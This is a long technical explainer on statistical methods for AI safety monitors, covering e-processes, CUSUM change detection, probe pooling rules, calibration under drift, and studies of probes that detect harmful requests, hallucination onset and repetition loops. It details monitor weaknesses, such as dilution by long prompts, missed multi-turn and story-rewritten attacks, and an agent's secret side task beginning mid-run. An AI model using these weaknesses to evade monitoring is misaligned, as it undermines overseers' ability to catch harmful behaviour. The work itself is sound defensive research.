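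On a bad run, the logarithm of the product grows on average by the KL divergence at each reading. At 0.5 nats per reading, it takes about nine readings to reach log 100 = 4.6, or 10 or 11 with overshoot. A probe with half the separation between bad and benign readings gives a quarter of the evidence per reading, 0.125 nats, and would need about 37 readings, not counting overshoot.

Being able to stop at any time lowers the detection rate. Within 16 readings, the product reaches 100 on about 85% of bad runs, compared with 95% for the fixed test. Its false-alarm rate over those readings is about 0.5%, which is below the allowed rate. Overshoot accounts for part of that difference. The rest arises because Ville's inequality also allows for false alarms after the sixteenth reading, when the run is already over.

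A developer who knows the maximum length of a run can recover some of this loss. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how to lower the threshold if the developer commits to a maximum number of readings. With a maximum of 16, the threshold in the running example falls from 100 to about 50 and detection rises to about 89%. The guarantee may not hold if the monitor continues past the maximum. Fischer and Ramdas instead keep the threshold and enlarge each factor of the product as much as they can without raising its expected value above 1. In computing that expected value, they count a factor that would take the product past the threshold as only reaching it. The resulting test never raises an alarm later than the original.

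### Estimating the ratio from labelled runs

All of this assumes that the developer knows f₀ and f₁. E-valuator, the method that Sadhuka and colleagues published in December 2025, estimates their ratio from runs that people or programs have already labelled. It is meant to predict when an agent will get a task wrong, so "bad" means an unsuccessful run and "benign" a successful one. The readings come from external verifiers instead of activation probes. For agents that use tools, Claude Haiku 3.5 processes the run after each tool call and outputs a probability of success. For a model that reasons step by step, the verifier is a process reward model, which is trained to score each step of a solution.

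At each step t, E-valuator fits a logistic regression that takes the first t scores and estimates the probability g that the run will succeed. It then calculates

ratio = [(1 − g)/g] × [π/(1 − π)]

where π is the share of labelled runs that succeeded. The first factor is the odds of failure given the scores, and the second removes the effect of the base rate, leaving the likelihood ratio. Because each regression uses the whole history of scores, it can learn that the tenth score mostly repeats the first nine. Multiplying separate ratios for each reading would miss this.

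An alarm at 1/α has the guarantee from Ville's inequality if the ratio is exact, but may not if the ratio is estimated. Suppose, in the running example, that a developer estimates the benign mean as 0 when it is really 0.2. Each factor then has an expected value of e^0.2 = 1.22 in the benign state, and the expected product after 20 readings is 55 instead of 1. With an alarm at 100, about 4% of benign runs eventually raise one, compared with at most 1% if the ratio were exact. E-valuator has a further problem because it fits a separate regression at every step and does not constrain the estimates to be consistent from one step to the next.

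The main version of E-valuator therefore drops the 1/α threshold. It fits the regressions on half of the labelled runs and applies the ranking procedure described earlier to the estimated ratios of the successful runs in the other half. A poor estimate of the ratio then reduces detection but doesn't invalidate the false-alarm guarantee. To keep the overall false-alarm rate below 5%, Sadhuka and colleagues aim for 4.5% and accept a 0.5% chance that the calibration runs produce a threshold with a higher rate. The formula for the minimum number of units gives 116 successful runs for this target and 765 for a 1% limit.

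Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six datasets of mathematics problems and general or medical questions. They compared it with a variant of Ville's threshold that is easier to cross at the last step. This variant would also be valid if the ratio were exact, but with estimated ratios it exceeded its false-alarm limit on four of the six datasets. The table gives the results for HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, with a 40% false-alarm limit.

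| Rule | False alarms | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's stated probability, used directly | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, variant of Ville's threshold | 41% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, calibrated threshold (E-valuator) | 31% | 78% |
| Verifier's score, calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |

A 40% limit on false alarms would be far too loose for a safety monitor. The verifiers were weak, with average AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.70, and the experiment shows more about how accumulation can improve weak scores than about how well a deployed monitor would perform. The calibrated threshold on the raw score also produced far fewer false alarms than the limit allowed, which partly explains its low detection rate.

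Stopping flagged runs can also save tokens, a benefit that doesn't depend on safety. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, stopping the runs that E-valuator flagged used 84% of the original tokens, and the agent's accuracy was 49%, compared with 57% when every run finished.

### Does a simple threshold do as well?

Schirmer and colleagues repeated the comparison in July 2026 and found a much smaller difference. Their simple monitor raises an alarm the first time a verifier's score falls below a single calibrated threshold, and ignores all earlier scores. They compared it with two versions of E-valuator, one with the 1/α threshold and one with the calibrated threshold.

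The tests on MATH used solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5, which got 90% of problems right, and Mistral-7B, which got 26% right. The signal was the score from a process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. With similar guarantees, the simple monitor and the calibrated E-valuator detected about the same number of wrong solutions, but the simple monitor raised its alarms earlier, about halfway through a solution. The 1/α version exceeded its false-alarm limit on Mistral's solutions at both 5% and 10%, which can happen when the ratios are estimated. It stayed within its limit in the other tests.

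They also tested the monitors on harmful conversations. On a dataset called FineHarm, with a verifier fine-tuned to detect harm token by token, the simple monitor had the highest detection rate, catching almost everything. For conversations in which people had tried to provoke a model into harmful answers, the verifier was Llama Guard, a general safety classifier that its developers hadn't trained to give such early warnings. The calibrated E-valuator did best on these conversations, but its detection rate stayed below 80%.

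The earlier alarms are an advantage, since an alarm halfway through can prevent the rest of a harmful answer. But the average delay counts only the bad runs that a monitor catches, so a monitor that catches the obvious failures and misses the subtle ones will look faster than one that catches both. Schirmer and colleagues note that the E-valuator versions found more of the wrong solutions but took longer. A fairer comparison would measure delay on the runs that both monitors caught.

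The two studies used different verifiers, and the pattern of evidence probably differed too, which may explain why accumulation helped much more in one than in the other. A solution to a mathematics problem can fail because of one wrong step. If the verifier is good enough to give that step a very low score, the lowest score already contains most of the evidence, and adding the others helps little. If a weak verifier gives slightly low scores throughout a failed run, accumulation helps more because the evidence is spread across many scores. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

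In a further test, Schirmer and colleagues replaced the reward model with a signal that takes almost no extra computation, the probability Mistral had assigned to each token it wrote. They scored each step by its least probable token. At a false-alarm rate of about 30%, detection fell from over 90% with the reward model to about 50%. These probabilities come from the monitored model's normal output calculation, not from a probe reading its activations. Neither study shows how E-valuator would perform on activation probes, whose readings arrive at every token and may be much more correlated.

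A developer who wants Ville's guarantee without knowing the exact likelihood ratio can allow a margin in the benign mean, for example by assuming only that it is at most 0.2. The likelihood ratio of mean 1 against mean 0.2 has an expected value of at most 1 for every benign mean in that range, so its running product is a valid e-process for all of them. Each bad reading then adds 0.32 nats on average instead of 0.5, so reaching 100 takes about 14 readings instead of nine, ignoring overshoot. The guarantee still requires the readings to be independent and have the assumed spread, and a shared offset would violate the independence requirement.

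### Maximum, mean or sliding window

Most probe monitors pool the token scores by a fixed rule and calibrate a threshold on the result, without estimating likelihood ratios. A simple calculation shows that the best rule depends on how the evidence is spread over the run. It uses runs of 100 independent readings from the running example, with each rule's threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate per run. The middle rule divides the run into ten blocks of ten readings and uses the highest block average.

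| What the bad run looks like | Highest reading | Highest block average | Mean of all readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 readings have mean 1 | 68% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| Ten in a row have mean 1 | 15% | 74% | 26% |
| One reading has mean 5 | 96% | 20% | 13% |

The maximum catches a single very strong reading but wastes weak evidence that lasts, while the mean uses lasting evidence but dilutes a single strong reading. Block averages do best when the bad stretch is about as long as a block. The 74% detection rate is for a stretch that fills exactly one block, and it drops to 33% if the stretch is split evenly between two blocks. A sliding window, which averages the most recent readings at every step, avoids this problem. It also gives the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm, so its threshold has to be a little higher.

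Softmax pooling is a compromise that behaves much like the maximum. It averages the scores with weights proportional to e^score, so a token that scores 5 points above another counts about 150 times as much. An attention probe learns a separate set of weights that determine how much each token counts. Both methods are designed to use the complete text, whereas a sliding window can raise an alarm while the model is still writing.

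When a rule for combining scores is close to taking the maximum, one alarming word can dominate the result. He, Sel and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, using activation probes for requests about biological and chemical weapons. One of their examples is a novelist who wants names for fictional diseases and suggests "Neo-Ebola". An existing sliding-window probe flagged this harmless request because the probe's training had rewarded a few very high scores.

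He et al. changed the training so that the probe needs evidence from several places in a text. They average the scores over windows of 16 tokens, take the eight windows with the highest averages, and train the probe on the mean of those eight. The probe then has to score all eight windows high in a harmful text and low in a benign one. They also penalise uneven window scores in benign texts, which discourages the probe from reacting sharply to single words. The deployed monitor instead uses a running average of the window scores, in which the newest window has a weight of 10%.

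The requirement is weaker than it sounds because the windows overlap. Eight consecutive windows cover only 23 tokens, and a single token can belong to as many as 16 windows, so one extreme score can still raise all eight. The training discourages this reliance on one token but doesn't prevent it.

It nevertheless worked well where benign and harmful texts share a vocabulary. On Llama-3.1-8B, the new training raised the AUROC on biological texts from the existing sliding-window probe's 97.4% to 98.2%. Detection at a 1% false-alarm rate improved much more, by 35.55%. The researchers also measured performance only at false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%, with 100% as a perfect score. On this measure, the existing sliding-window training scored 65%, training on the eight highest windows scored 79%, and adding the penalty on benign texts raised the score to 82%.

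Results improved when He and colleagues raised the required support from four windows to eight, but got worse at 16, presumably because the extra windows contained little evidence. Penalising uneven scores in harmful texts as well as benign ones also reduced accuracy in most of their tests. A harmful request may occupy only one sentence of a long conversation, so scores across that conversation should be uneven.

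The simpler rules did better on several other datasets. The tests by He and colleagues used high-stakes conversations from McKenzie and colleagues, which average about 300 tokens, compared with about 3,000 for the weapons texts. On one set of medical dialogues, plain averaging scored 98% on the low-false-alarm measure and the new method 91%. On a set of conversations with an AI assistant, softmax pooling scored 77% and the new method 74%. But on one set of biological conversations, with the model Gemma 2 9B, plain averaging scored 26% and the new method 74%. A developer can't choose a pooling rule from the average result across such different tests, and should compare rules on runs of the length and kind that the monitor will be used on.

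Long benign conversations full of technical terms remained difficult for the probes. The probes also mistook advice about *Plague Inc.*, a game in which players spread a disease, for help with a real attack. Averaging over windows reduces the effect of one alarming word, but these conversations contain alarming words throughout, so every window has the same error.

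## Detecting when a hidden state begins

Many failures begin partway through a run. An agent may do honest work for forty steps before it starts on a secret side task, and an answer may be accurate until one invented detail. Tests that add up evidence from the start of a run handle these cases badly. In the running example, each benign reading lowers the total log-likelihood ratio by 0.5 on average. If the first 100 readings are benign, the total is about −50 when the bad state begins. Each bad reading then raises it by 0.5 on average, so it takes about 109 of them to reach log 100 = 4.6, the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate. An SPRT would usually have stopped long before the bad state began.

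Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. Readings follow one distribution, f₀, until an unknown onset, and another, f₁, afterwards. The aim is to raise an alarm soon after the onset but rarely before it. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) traces the subject to factory quality control. Walter Shewhart had engineers plot each measurement on a chart and raise an alarm at the first one outside fixed limits. E. S. Page later proposed adding past measurements to the current one so that small changes would show sooner.

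### Run length and delay

The average run length is the mean number of benign readings before a false alarm. The detection delay is the number of readings from the onset to the alarm, counting the first bad reading. A higher threshold increases both.

Whether an average run length (ARL) of 1,000 is cautious depends on how long the runs are. For the methods below, the waiting time for a false alarm is roughly exponential, so a benign run of n readings raises one with probability about 1 − e^(−n/ARL). At an ARL of 1,000, about 39% of benign runs with 500 readings would raise a false alarm. Reducing that to 1% requires an ARL of about 50,000.

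Shewhart's rule applies a threshold to each reading separately. For an ARL of 1,000 in the running example, the threshold is 3.09. After the change, a reading exceeds it only 1.8% of the time, so the average delay is about 55 readings. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) note in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* that this rule has the best chance of catching a change at the very reading where it occurs. That is useful when one reading can settle the question, but with readings this weak, the rule discards nearly all the evidence.

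### CUSUM

Page's method, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), keeps a running total of log-likelihood ratios but never lets it fall below zero:

W₀ = 0, and Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓ(xₙ))

The monitor raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h. During the benign part of a run, W keeps falling back to zero, so evidence from a long benign stretch doesn't accumulate and delay the alarm once the bad state begins. After the onset, W tends to rise.

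In the running example, ℓ(x) = x − ½, and a threshold of about 5.1 gives an ARL of 1,000. The table shows ten readings, with the onset at the fifth. The last column is for the forward filter, described next.

| Reading | Value | Log-likelihood ratio | Total without resets | CUSUM | Filter's probability of the bad state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.9% |
| 2 | −0.9 | −1.4 | −1.5 | 0 | 0.5% |
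| 3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | −0.9 | 0.6 | 2.6% |
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.2 | 0.3 | 2.7% |
| 5 (onset) | 1.3 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 1.1 | 7.8% |
| 6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 1.4 | 11% |
| 7 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 44% |
| 9 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 77% |
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 4.2 | 5.7 | 92% |

CUSUM raises an alarm at reading 10, the sixth bad reading. That is quicker than usual because these bad readings happen to average 1.4 instead of 1.

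Resetting the total to zero has the same effect as choosing the onset with hindsight. At every reading, W equals the largest sum of log-likelihood ratios over all stretches that end there, or zero if every such sum is negative. The final total of 5.7 is the sum from reading 3 onwards. CUSUM therefore also estimates the onset, as the first reading after the total was last zero. Here the estimate is two readings early, but a reviewer could still use it to decide where to start reading in a long transcript.

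### The forward filter

CUSUM doesn't give the probability that the state is bad. The forward filter does, if the developer can say how often the bad state begins. It treats the run as a hidden Markov model with two states. Let ρ be the chance that a benign state turns bad before the next reading, and r the chance that a bad state ends. If p is the current probability of the bad state, each new reading x takes two steps:

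1. Allow for a change of state: p̃ = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)ρ.
2. Multiply the odds p̃/(1 − p̃) by the likelihood ratio f₁(x)/f₀(x), and convert the result back to a probability.

The table uses ρ = 0.01 and r = 0, so a benign system has a 1% chance of entering the bad state at each reading, and the bad state is permanent. After reading 6, the probability that the system is in the bad state is 11.5%. The chance of a new onset before reading 7 raises this to 12.4%, or odds of 0.141. Reading 7 has a likelihood ratio of e^1.6 = 4.95, which raises the odds to 0.70 and the probability to 41%.

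The final probability depends heavily on ρ because of the base-rate problem. If onsets occur at one in 10,000 benign readings, the same ten readings give a probability of about 9% instead of 92%.

If the developer does know ρ, they can set the alarm to go off when the filter's probability reaches a fixed threshold. Albert Shiryaev proved in the 1960s that, for a permanent change with a constant chance of onset, this rule gives the shortest average delay for a given share of premature alarms. With a threshold of 99%, at most 1% of alarms come before the onset. Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated the rule with the running example's two distributions and ρ = 0.01. At 99%, 0.56% of alarms came too early, and the average delay was 13.9 readings. At 90%, 5.9% came too early, and the average delay was 8.9 readings.

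The filter can also handle a bad state that ends, which CUSUM handles only crudely, through its resets. Suppose the bad state has a 9% chance of ending before each new reading, and p has reached 60%. The filter's first step then lowers p to about 55% before the new reading arrives. Earlier readings count for less because the state they detected may already be over.

### Lorden's bound

How short can the delay be? *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Gary Lorden's work, credits him with the first theory that doesn't need to know how often onsets occur. Lorden required a minimum ARL and measured the delay in the worst case, for the least convenient onset and the least convenient readings before it. In 1971 he showed that, as the ARL grows, the delay of any rule is at least about

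ln(ARL) / KL divergence

and that CUSUM achieves this. George Moustakides later proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure at every ARL, not just in the limit.

In the running example, one false alarm per 1,000 readings therefore costs about ln(1,000)/0.5, or 14 readings of delay.

The logarithm comes from a version of the betting argument for e-processes. A gambler receives a new dollar before every reading, adds it to any winnings, and bets everything on the state being bad. If the state is benign, the bets are fair, so the gambler's expected wealth after n readings is n dollars. When the CUSUM total reaches h and triggers the alarm, the dollar from the best starting point has grown to at least e^h, so the gambler has at least that much. Expected wealth at the alarm equals the expected number of readings taken to reach it, so the ARL is at least e^h. A threshold of ln(1,000),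 or about 6.9, therefore guarantees an ARL of at least 1,000. At 0.5 nats per bad reading, the total reaches that threshold in about 14 readings.

That threshold is stricter than necessary. In the running example, it gives an ARL of about 6,400, while a threshold of 5.1 is enough for an ARL of 1,000. The table compares average delays at different ARLs. In each case, CUSUM's threshold is set to give exactly the stated ARL, and the onset arrives when CUSUM's total is zero.

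| Average run length | Delay with a single-reading threshold | Delay with CUSUM | Lorden's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 6 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 55 | 10 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 305 | 15 | 18 |
| 100,000 | 1,827 | 20 | 23 |

In every row, CUSUM's delay is three or four readings shorter than the formula gives. This is consistent with Lorden's result, which concerns the limit of very long run lengths, where a difference that small is negligible. At the run lengths people use, though, the formula is not a strict lower bound on the delay, and it can be off by half when the delay is short.

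The table shows that false alarms can be made much rarer with little added delay. With CUSUM, each tenfold increase in the ARL adds about five readings to the delay. For benign runs of 500 readings, reducing the share with false alarms from 39% to 1% raises the delay from about 10 readings to 18. A better probe shortens the delay more than a looser threshold does. Doubling the separation between bad and benign readings cuts Lorden's figure to a quarter.

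### When the assumptions are wrong

These delays assume that the developer knows f₀ and f₁, that readings are independent and that the bad state lasts. CUSUM still works fairly well when the guess about f₁ is wrong. If bad readings average 0.5 instead of the expected 1, the delay at an ARL of 1,000 rises to about 39 readings, compared with 31 for a CUSUM designed for 0.5. A developer who can't specify a single mean for bad readings can compute the total for many possible means and use the highest, or use a weighted average of the likelihood ratios. Xie and colleagues note that these versions generally can't be computed by updating one running number, so they need more memory and computation, and implementations often look back over only a limited window.

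A shared offset does more harm, as it does to an SPRT, but here it can be partly corrected if the run starts out benign, because the opening readings then give an estimate of the offset. When readings from the same run have a correlation of 0.2, subtracting the average of the first 20 from all later ones cuts the variance of the shared error from 0.2 to 0.04. However, a run that was bad from the start would then look normal.

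*Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) points out that average delay may be the wrong criterion when a bad state lasts a limited time and an alarm after it ends is as bad as a miss. The relevant measure is then the chance of an alarm before the state ends. In the running example with an ARL of 1,000, CUSUM misses somewhat less than half of bad states that last ten readings.

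Replacing the likelihood ratio with a bet avoids the need for exact distributions, but it still requires a bound on the signal's expected level before the hidden state begins. Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models*, monitored a small reasoning model, including a version compressed to 4 bits, as it solved school mathematics problems. Their signal is a score a between 0 and 1 that combines verbatim repetition in the text with spikes in the model's uncertainty, rather than a probe's output. Each token multiplies the evidence by 1 + λ(a − μ₀), where μ₀ is the level expected in healthy text and λ sets the size of the bet. If the expected score never exceeds μ₀ while the text is healthy, whatever came before, the running product is an e-process. Raising an alarm when the product reaches 20 then gives a false-alarm rate of at most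 5% per run.

Their monitor resets the logarithm of the product at zero, as CUSUM does, so that guarantee no longer holds. With resets, an alarm threshold of 20 guarantees only an average run length (ARL) of at least 20 tokens. The results also depend on the level μ₀. A first attempt set it to 0.15, below the healthy average of 0.23, and the monitor raised an alarm on 93% to 95% of all solutions. With μ₀ at 0.41, the measured false-alarm rate was about 20%, still four times the nominal 5%, and the monitor caught 46% of the compressed model's failures. The researchers acknowledge this gap and suggest e-detectors, which can guarantee an ARL. An e-detector adds together e-processes started at successive readings, like the gambler starting with a new dollar each time.

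A simpler fix is to score each run by its highest CUSUM total and apply the ranking procedure to the scores of whole benign runs. As with E-valuator, errors in the ratios then cause missed or delayed detections but don't push false alarms above the limit.

CUSUM works best on a signal that changes sharply. In *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) used it to detect when a reasoning model settles on an answer. After each step, they prompted the model for an interim answer and measured its entropy, or how widely the model spread probability over possible next tokens. The entropy typically dropped abruptly. Stopping at the CUSUM alarm gave an average accuracy of 63.1% with 11.1% fewer tokens, compared with accuracies of 59.8% and 58.7% for two other early-stopping methods. A model that begins to deceive may not produce such a clear signal.

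### Catching a hallucination as it starts

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applied this theory to hallucination in language models. The test data are 2,700 responses from the RAGTruth dataset, in which human annotators marked every hallucinated passage, and 943 of the responses contain at least one. In the training data, a faithful token had a 0.44% chance of being followed by a hallucinated one. A hallucinated token had a 90.7% chance of being followed by another, so hallucinated passages averaged about 11 tokens.

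Itkin's detectors use 33 features of each token instead of activations. These features are text statistics, signals from a model that judges whether one text entails another, and the probabilities the generating model gave to its tokens. Itkin estimated the KL divergence between hallucinated and faithful tokens at 3.5 nats. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, Lorden's formula then gives a lower bound on the detection delay of ln(100)/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens.

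This floor is rough, partly because the estimate of 3.5 nats assumes that each feature is normally distributed and independent of the others. A second estimate that didn't assume normality gave 2.8 nats and a floor of 1.6 tokens. Many of the features also change slowly from token to token, so each token supplies less new evidence than the formula assumes. The formula itself could also be far off at an ARL as short as 100.

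The detectors came nowhere near it. All the results below are at an ARL of 100.

| Detector | Average delay among caught onsets | Onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear score for each token | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Decision trees, each token separately | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network with a threshold | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

A recurrent network carries a summary of earlier tokens forward, so it can learn to accumulate evidence. Decision trees without accumulation gave most of its advantage over the linear score, cutting the detection delay by 12.9 tokens. Adding CUSUM to the trees cut another 4.5, and the further gain from the recurrent network was within the noise. A CUSUM built on the 33 normal distributions took about 41 tokens to detect the state, longer than the linear score took without accumulation.

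The delays of 11 to 13 tokens cover only detected onsets, and both versions of the recurrent network missed more than two-thirds of onsets. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting to the end of the response, the average delay was 56 to 66 tokens.

The permitted false-alarm rate was also high. Responses averaged about 120 tokens, so at one false alarm per 100 tokens, randomly timed false alarms would occur in about 70% of clean responses. Itkin notes that limiting them to 1% of responses would require a rate of about one per 10,000 tokens.

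At such a loose setting, even a detector that raises alarms at random would catch some onsets. Suppose it raises an alarm once per 100 tokens on average, and a response has 120 tokens, with the hallucination starting halfway through. The detector stays silent until the onset 55% of the time, and then has a 45% chance of raising an alarm before the end. It would therefore catch about 25% of onsets, with an average delay of 27 tokens. By this rough comparison, the linear score's delay of 31 tokens is no evidence that it is fast, while the recurrent network's delay is clearly better than chance. The shares of onsets caught are weak evidence that any of the detectors works.

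Itkin traces much of the gap between 11.5 tokens and the floor to the score. For any score, the delay of a CUSUM is approximately ln(ARL)/I, where I is the rate at which the score supplies usable evidence. If the score is roughly normal,

I = (difference between the bad and benign means)² / (2 × benign variance)

This rate can't exceed the KL divergence of the features, and equals it only if the score is a linear function of the true log-likelihood ratio. The recurrent network's measured rate was 0.78 nats per token, a factor of 4.5 below the estimated 3.5. At that rate, the predicted delay is 5.9 tokens. Itkin attributes the remaining factor of two to the strong correlation between successive scores (0.94 for neighbouring tokens), combined with detection over too few tokens for the usual correction to apply.

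Multiplying a score by a constant changes neither I nor the delay, so rescaling its probabilities can't make the alarms faster. Itkin also tried adding information by generating five more answers and checking each token's sentence against them. This added an estimated 0.83 nats to the features, but the retrained detector was no faster. One likely reason is that a CUSUM on a single score depends on a shift in the mean, while hallucinated and faithful tokens differ mainly in how widely their features vary. The difference in means accounts for only 0.40 nats. Itkin suggests that probes of internal states might supply such a shift, though the study doesn't test any. A developer can check this for a probe by calculating I, which requires only the means and the benign variance of the probe's readings.

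### Warning before the onset

An alarm raised after the onset can limit the damage, but preventing it entirely requires an earlier alarm. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) tested whether activation probes can warn of a repetition loop before it starts. In such a loop, a model repeats itself until it runs out of tokens. They sampled ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts from three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A language model marked the first token of each loop, and human reviewers checked every mark in the test data.

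Their evaluation protocol, PREWARN, works for any failure with a marked onset:

1. Set the threshold on validation data to meet a chosen error limit, here the share of healthy responses that raise an alarm.
2. Run the monitor on the test data with that threshold.
3. Score each alarm by its position relative to the onset.

A high AUROC does not show that a probe gives early warning of looping. Since every looping response runs to the 4,096-token limit, a rule that flags only the last token of such a response has an AUROC of 0.999, even though its alarm always comes too late to be useful. Two probes on the same layer of the model Apertus had AUROCs of 0.9994 and 0.9991, but the first flagged 19% of the 256 tokens before the onset of looping and the second flagged 52%. De Negri and colleagues ranked 27 ways of training a probe and found that the ranking by AUROC poorly predicted which ones would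 flag those tokens.

The simplest probes, which read the model's own activations without changing them, gave these results:

| Model | Loops with a first alarm before the onset, 5% limit | Same, random alarms | Median first alarm, 5% limit | Median first alarm, 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before onset | 38 tokens after |
| Llama | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens before onset | 250 tokens after |
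| Mistral | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens after onset | 300 tokens after |

The percentages count only loops that set off an alarm at some point. At the 5% limit, nearly all loops did so for the probes. Other probes had small trained additions to the layers below them and needed a second pass through those layers. Across both kinds of probe, the median first alarm at the 5% limit came 137 to 232 tokens before the onset on Apertus and Llama, and 44 to 108 tokens after it on Mistral.

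The last column matters most for a monitor that runs on ordinary traffic. At a 1% limit, the median first alarm came after the onset on all three models, even with the probes that need more compute. The early warnings at the 5% limit are real, but they come from moderately high readings that fall below a stricter threshold.

In the theory of change detection, an alarm before the onset is a false alarm by definition. Itkin counts such an alarm as a miss, while De Negri and colleagues count it as a success. The two views are compatible if the model enters an earlier state that makes a loop likely, and the probe detects the beginning of that state. On Apertus and Llama, the probes flagged more tokens as the onset approached. On Mistral, they flagged tokens at about the same rate until the loop began, so there may be no earlier state to detect.

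Part of the warning may come from response length. On Apertus and Llama, loops usually began after the point where a healthy response would have ended, so a probe could do fairly well just by recognising that a response was long. The probes also flagged more tokens in long healthy responses than in short ones. On programming and medical questions from sources left out of training, the simple probes on Llama and Mistral still caught nearly all loops, but the share of first alarms that came before the onset fell to 20% and 12%. De Negri and colleagues place the onset at the start of the first cycle, before any text has repeated, and defining it later would make every probe look earlier.

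Requiring several flagged tokens in a row can suppress isolated false alarms. De Negri and colleagues tried requiring 16 and 64. The stricter rule allowed a lower threshold at the same 5% limit, so the probes flagged more of the tokens before the onset. But the first alarms came no earlier, because an alarm has to wait for the whole sequence. For one of the probes on Apertus, requiring 64 tokens reduced the median warning from 214 tokens to 177.

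This doesn't settle whether CUSUM would help, because a rule that counts consecutive flags ignores how high each reading is and resets after a single low one. In the closest test that De Negri and colleagues describe, Duan and colleagues applied a cumulative-sum rule to scores from last-layer activations. The rule detected 64% to 76% of loops before the repetition started, with a lead of more than 1,300 tokens. Its false-alarm rate was 24% to 34%, so the result provides little evidence of how CUSUM would perform at a 1% rate.

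## How calibration fails when the model or its inputs change

The threshold guarantees assume that the calibration cases and the cases a monitor scores later are exchangeable, so that a new benign run is equally likely to take any rank among the calibration runs. If users start sending longer prompts, or the developer updates the model, new benign runs may score higher than the old ones, and the guarantees no longer apply. More calibration data from before the change doesn't help, because it only estimates the old threshold more precisely. Gao's AgentDojo monitors, which raised nearly twice as many false alarms as their 10% limit allowed, probably failed for this reason.

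### How much a small drift costs

In the table, every threshold in the running example stays fixed while the mean of the benign readings rises. The last column is for a CUSUM with an average run length of 1,000.

| Rise in benign mean | False alarms, 5% threshold | 1% threshold | 0.1% threshold | CUSUM, readings per false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 7.4% | 1.7% | 0.19% | About 210 |
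| 0.5 | 13% | 3.4% | 0.48% | About 39 |
| 1 | 26% | 9.2% | 1.8% | About 10 |

A rise of half a standard deviation in the mean benign score would be hard to see in a plot, but at the 1% threshold it increases false alarms from 10,000 to 34,000 per million benign readings. The same rise multiplies false alarms by more at stricter thresholds because they are further out in the tail. CUSUM does worst because it accumulates the drift over successive readings. With a benign mean of 0.5, the log-likelihood ratio x − ½ averages zero, so the running total no longer tends to fall during benign readings.

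The AUROC can stay the same through all of this. If bad readings rise by the same amount as benign ones, it remains 0.76. A downward drift is even harder to notice because reviewers see only fewer alarms. If both means fall by 0.5, false alarms drop to 0.24% and detection at the 1% threshold drops from 9% to 3.4%.

The overall false-alarm rate can also change when the mix of requests shifts, even if each kind of request stays the same. In the earlier example, the false-alarm rate was 20% on fiction and 1% on everything else, which gave about 2% overall when fiction made up 5% of the traffic. If fiction grows to 20% of the traffic, the overall rate rises to 4.8%.

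### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

The most detailed evidence on changed inputs comes from Google DeepMind's January 2026 work on probes that detect cyberattack requests to Gemini. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts and on conversations with several turns. They then tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, which they made by surrounding a request with whole code repositories. They also tested the probes on attacks that build up over several turns and on attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story.

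| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean of all tokens | 14% | 99% | 0.5% | 63% | 48% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11% | 1.7% | 14% | 5% | 14% |
| Attention probe | 10% | 88% | 0% | 36% | 43% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29% | 36% |
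| Attention within short windows, highest window | 9% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 9% | 6% | 0.7% | 14% | 21% |

The mean fails on long prompts because thousands of harmless tokens dilute the attack. An attention probe can give suspicious tokens more weight, but its weights must still sum to 1 over the whole prompt, and the extra weight was evidently not enough at this length.

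Rules based on a maximum fail in the other direction, flagging long prompts too often because each extra token is another chance for a high score. One probe that took the maximum over tokens flagged 1.1% of short ordinary prompts and 82% of long ones.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected takes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and reports the highest average. Although it saw no long prompts in training, it did nearly as well on them as the attention probe trained on them, which cost 22 times as much to train. Setting a separate threshold for each range of prompt lengths would not fix a probe that averages over all tokens, because its scores on long attacks hardly differ from its scores on long ordinary prompts.

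Attacks that hide their purpose remain a problem. The selected probe missed 26% of the multi-turn attacks and 42% of the rewritten ones, and it flagged 11% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed fewer of both kinds of attack but flagged 20% of those harmless conversations. The linear probe with the highest running average does well on attacks only because it flags so much, including 75% of the same harmless conversations. The selected probe's overall error of 2.6% reflects little of its error on these attacks and conversations, because ordinary traffic carries most of the weight in the average.

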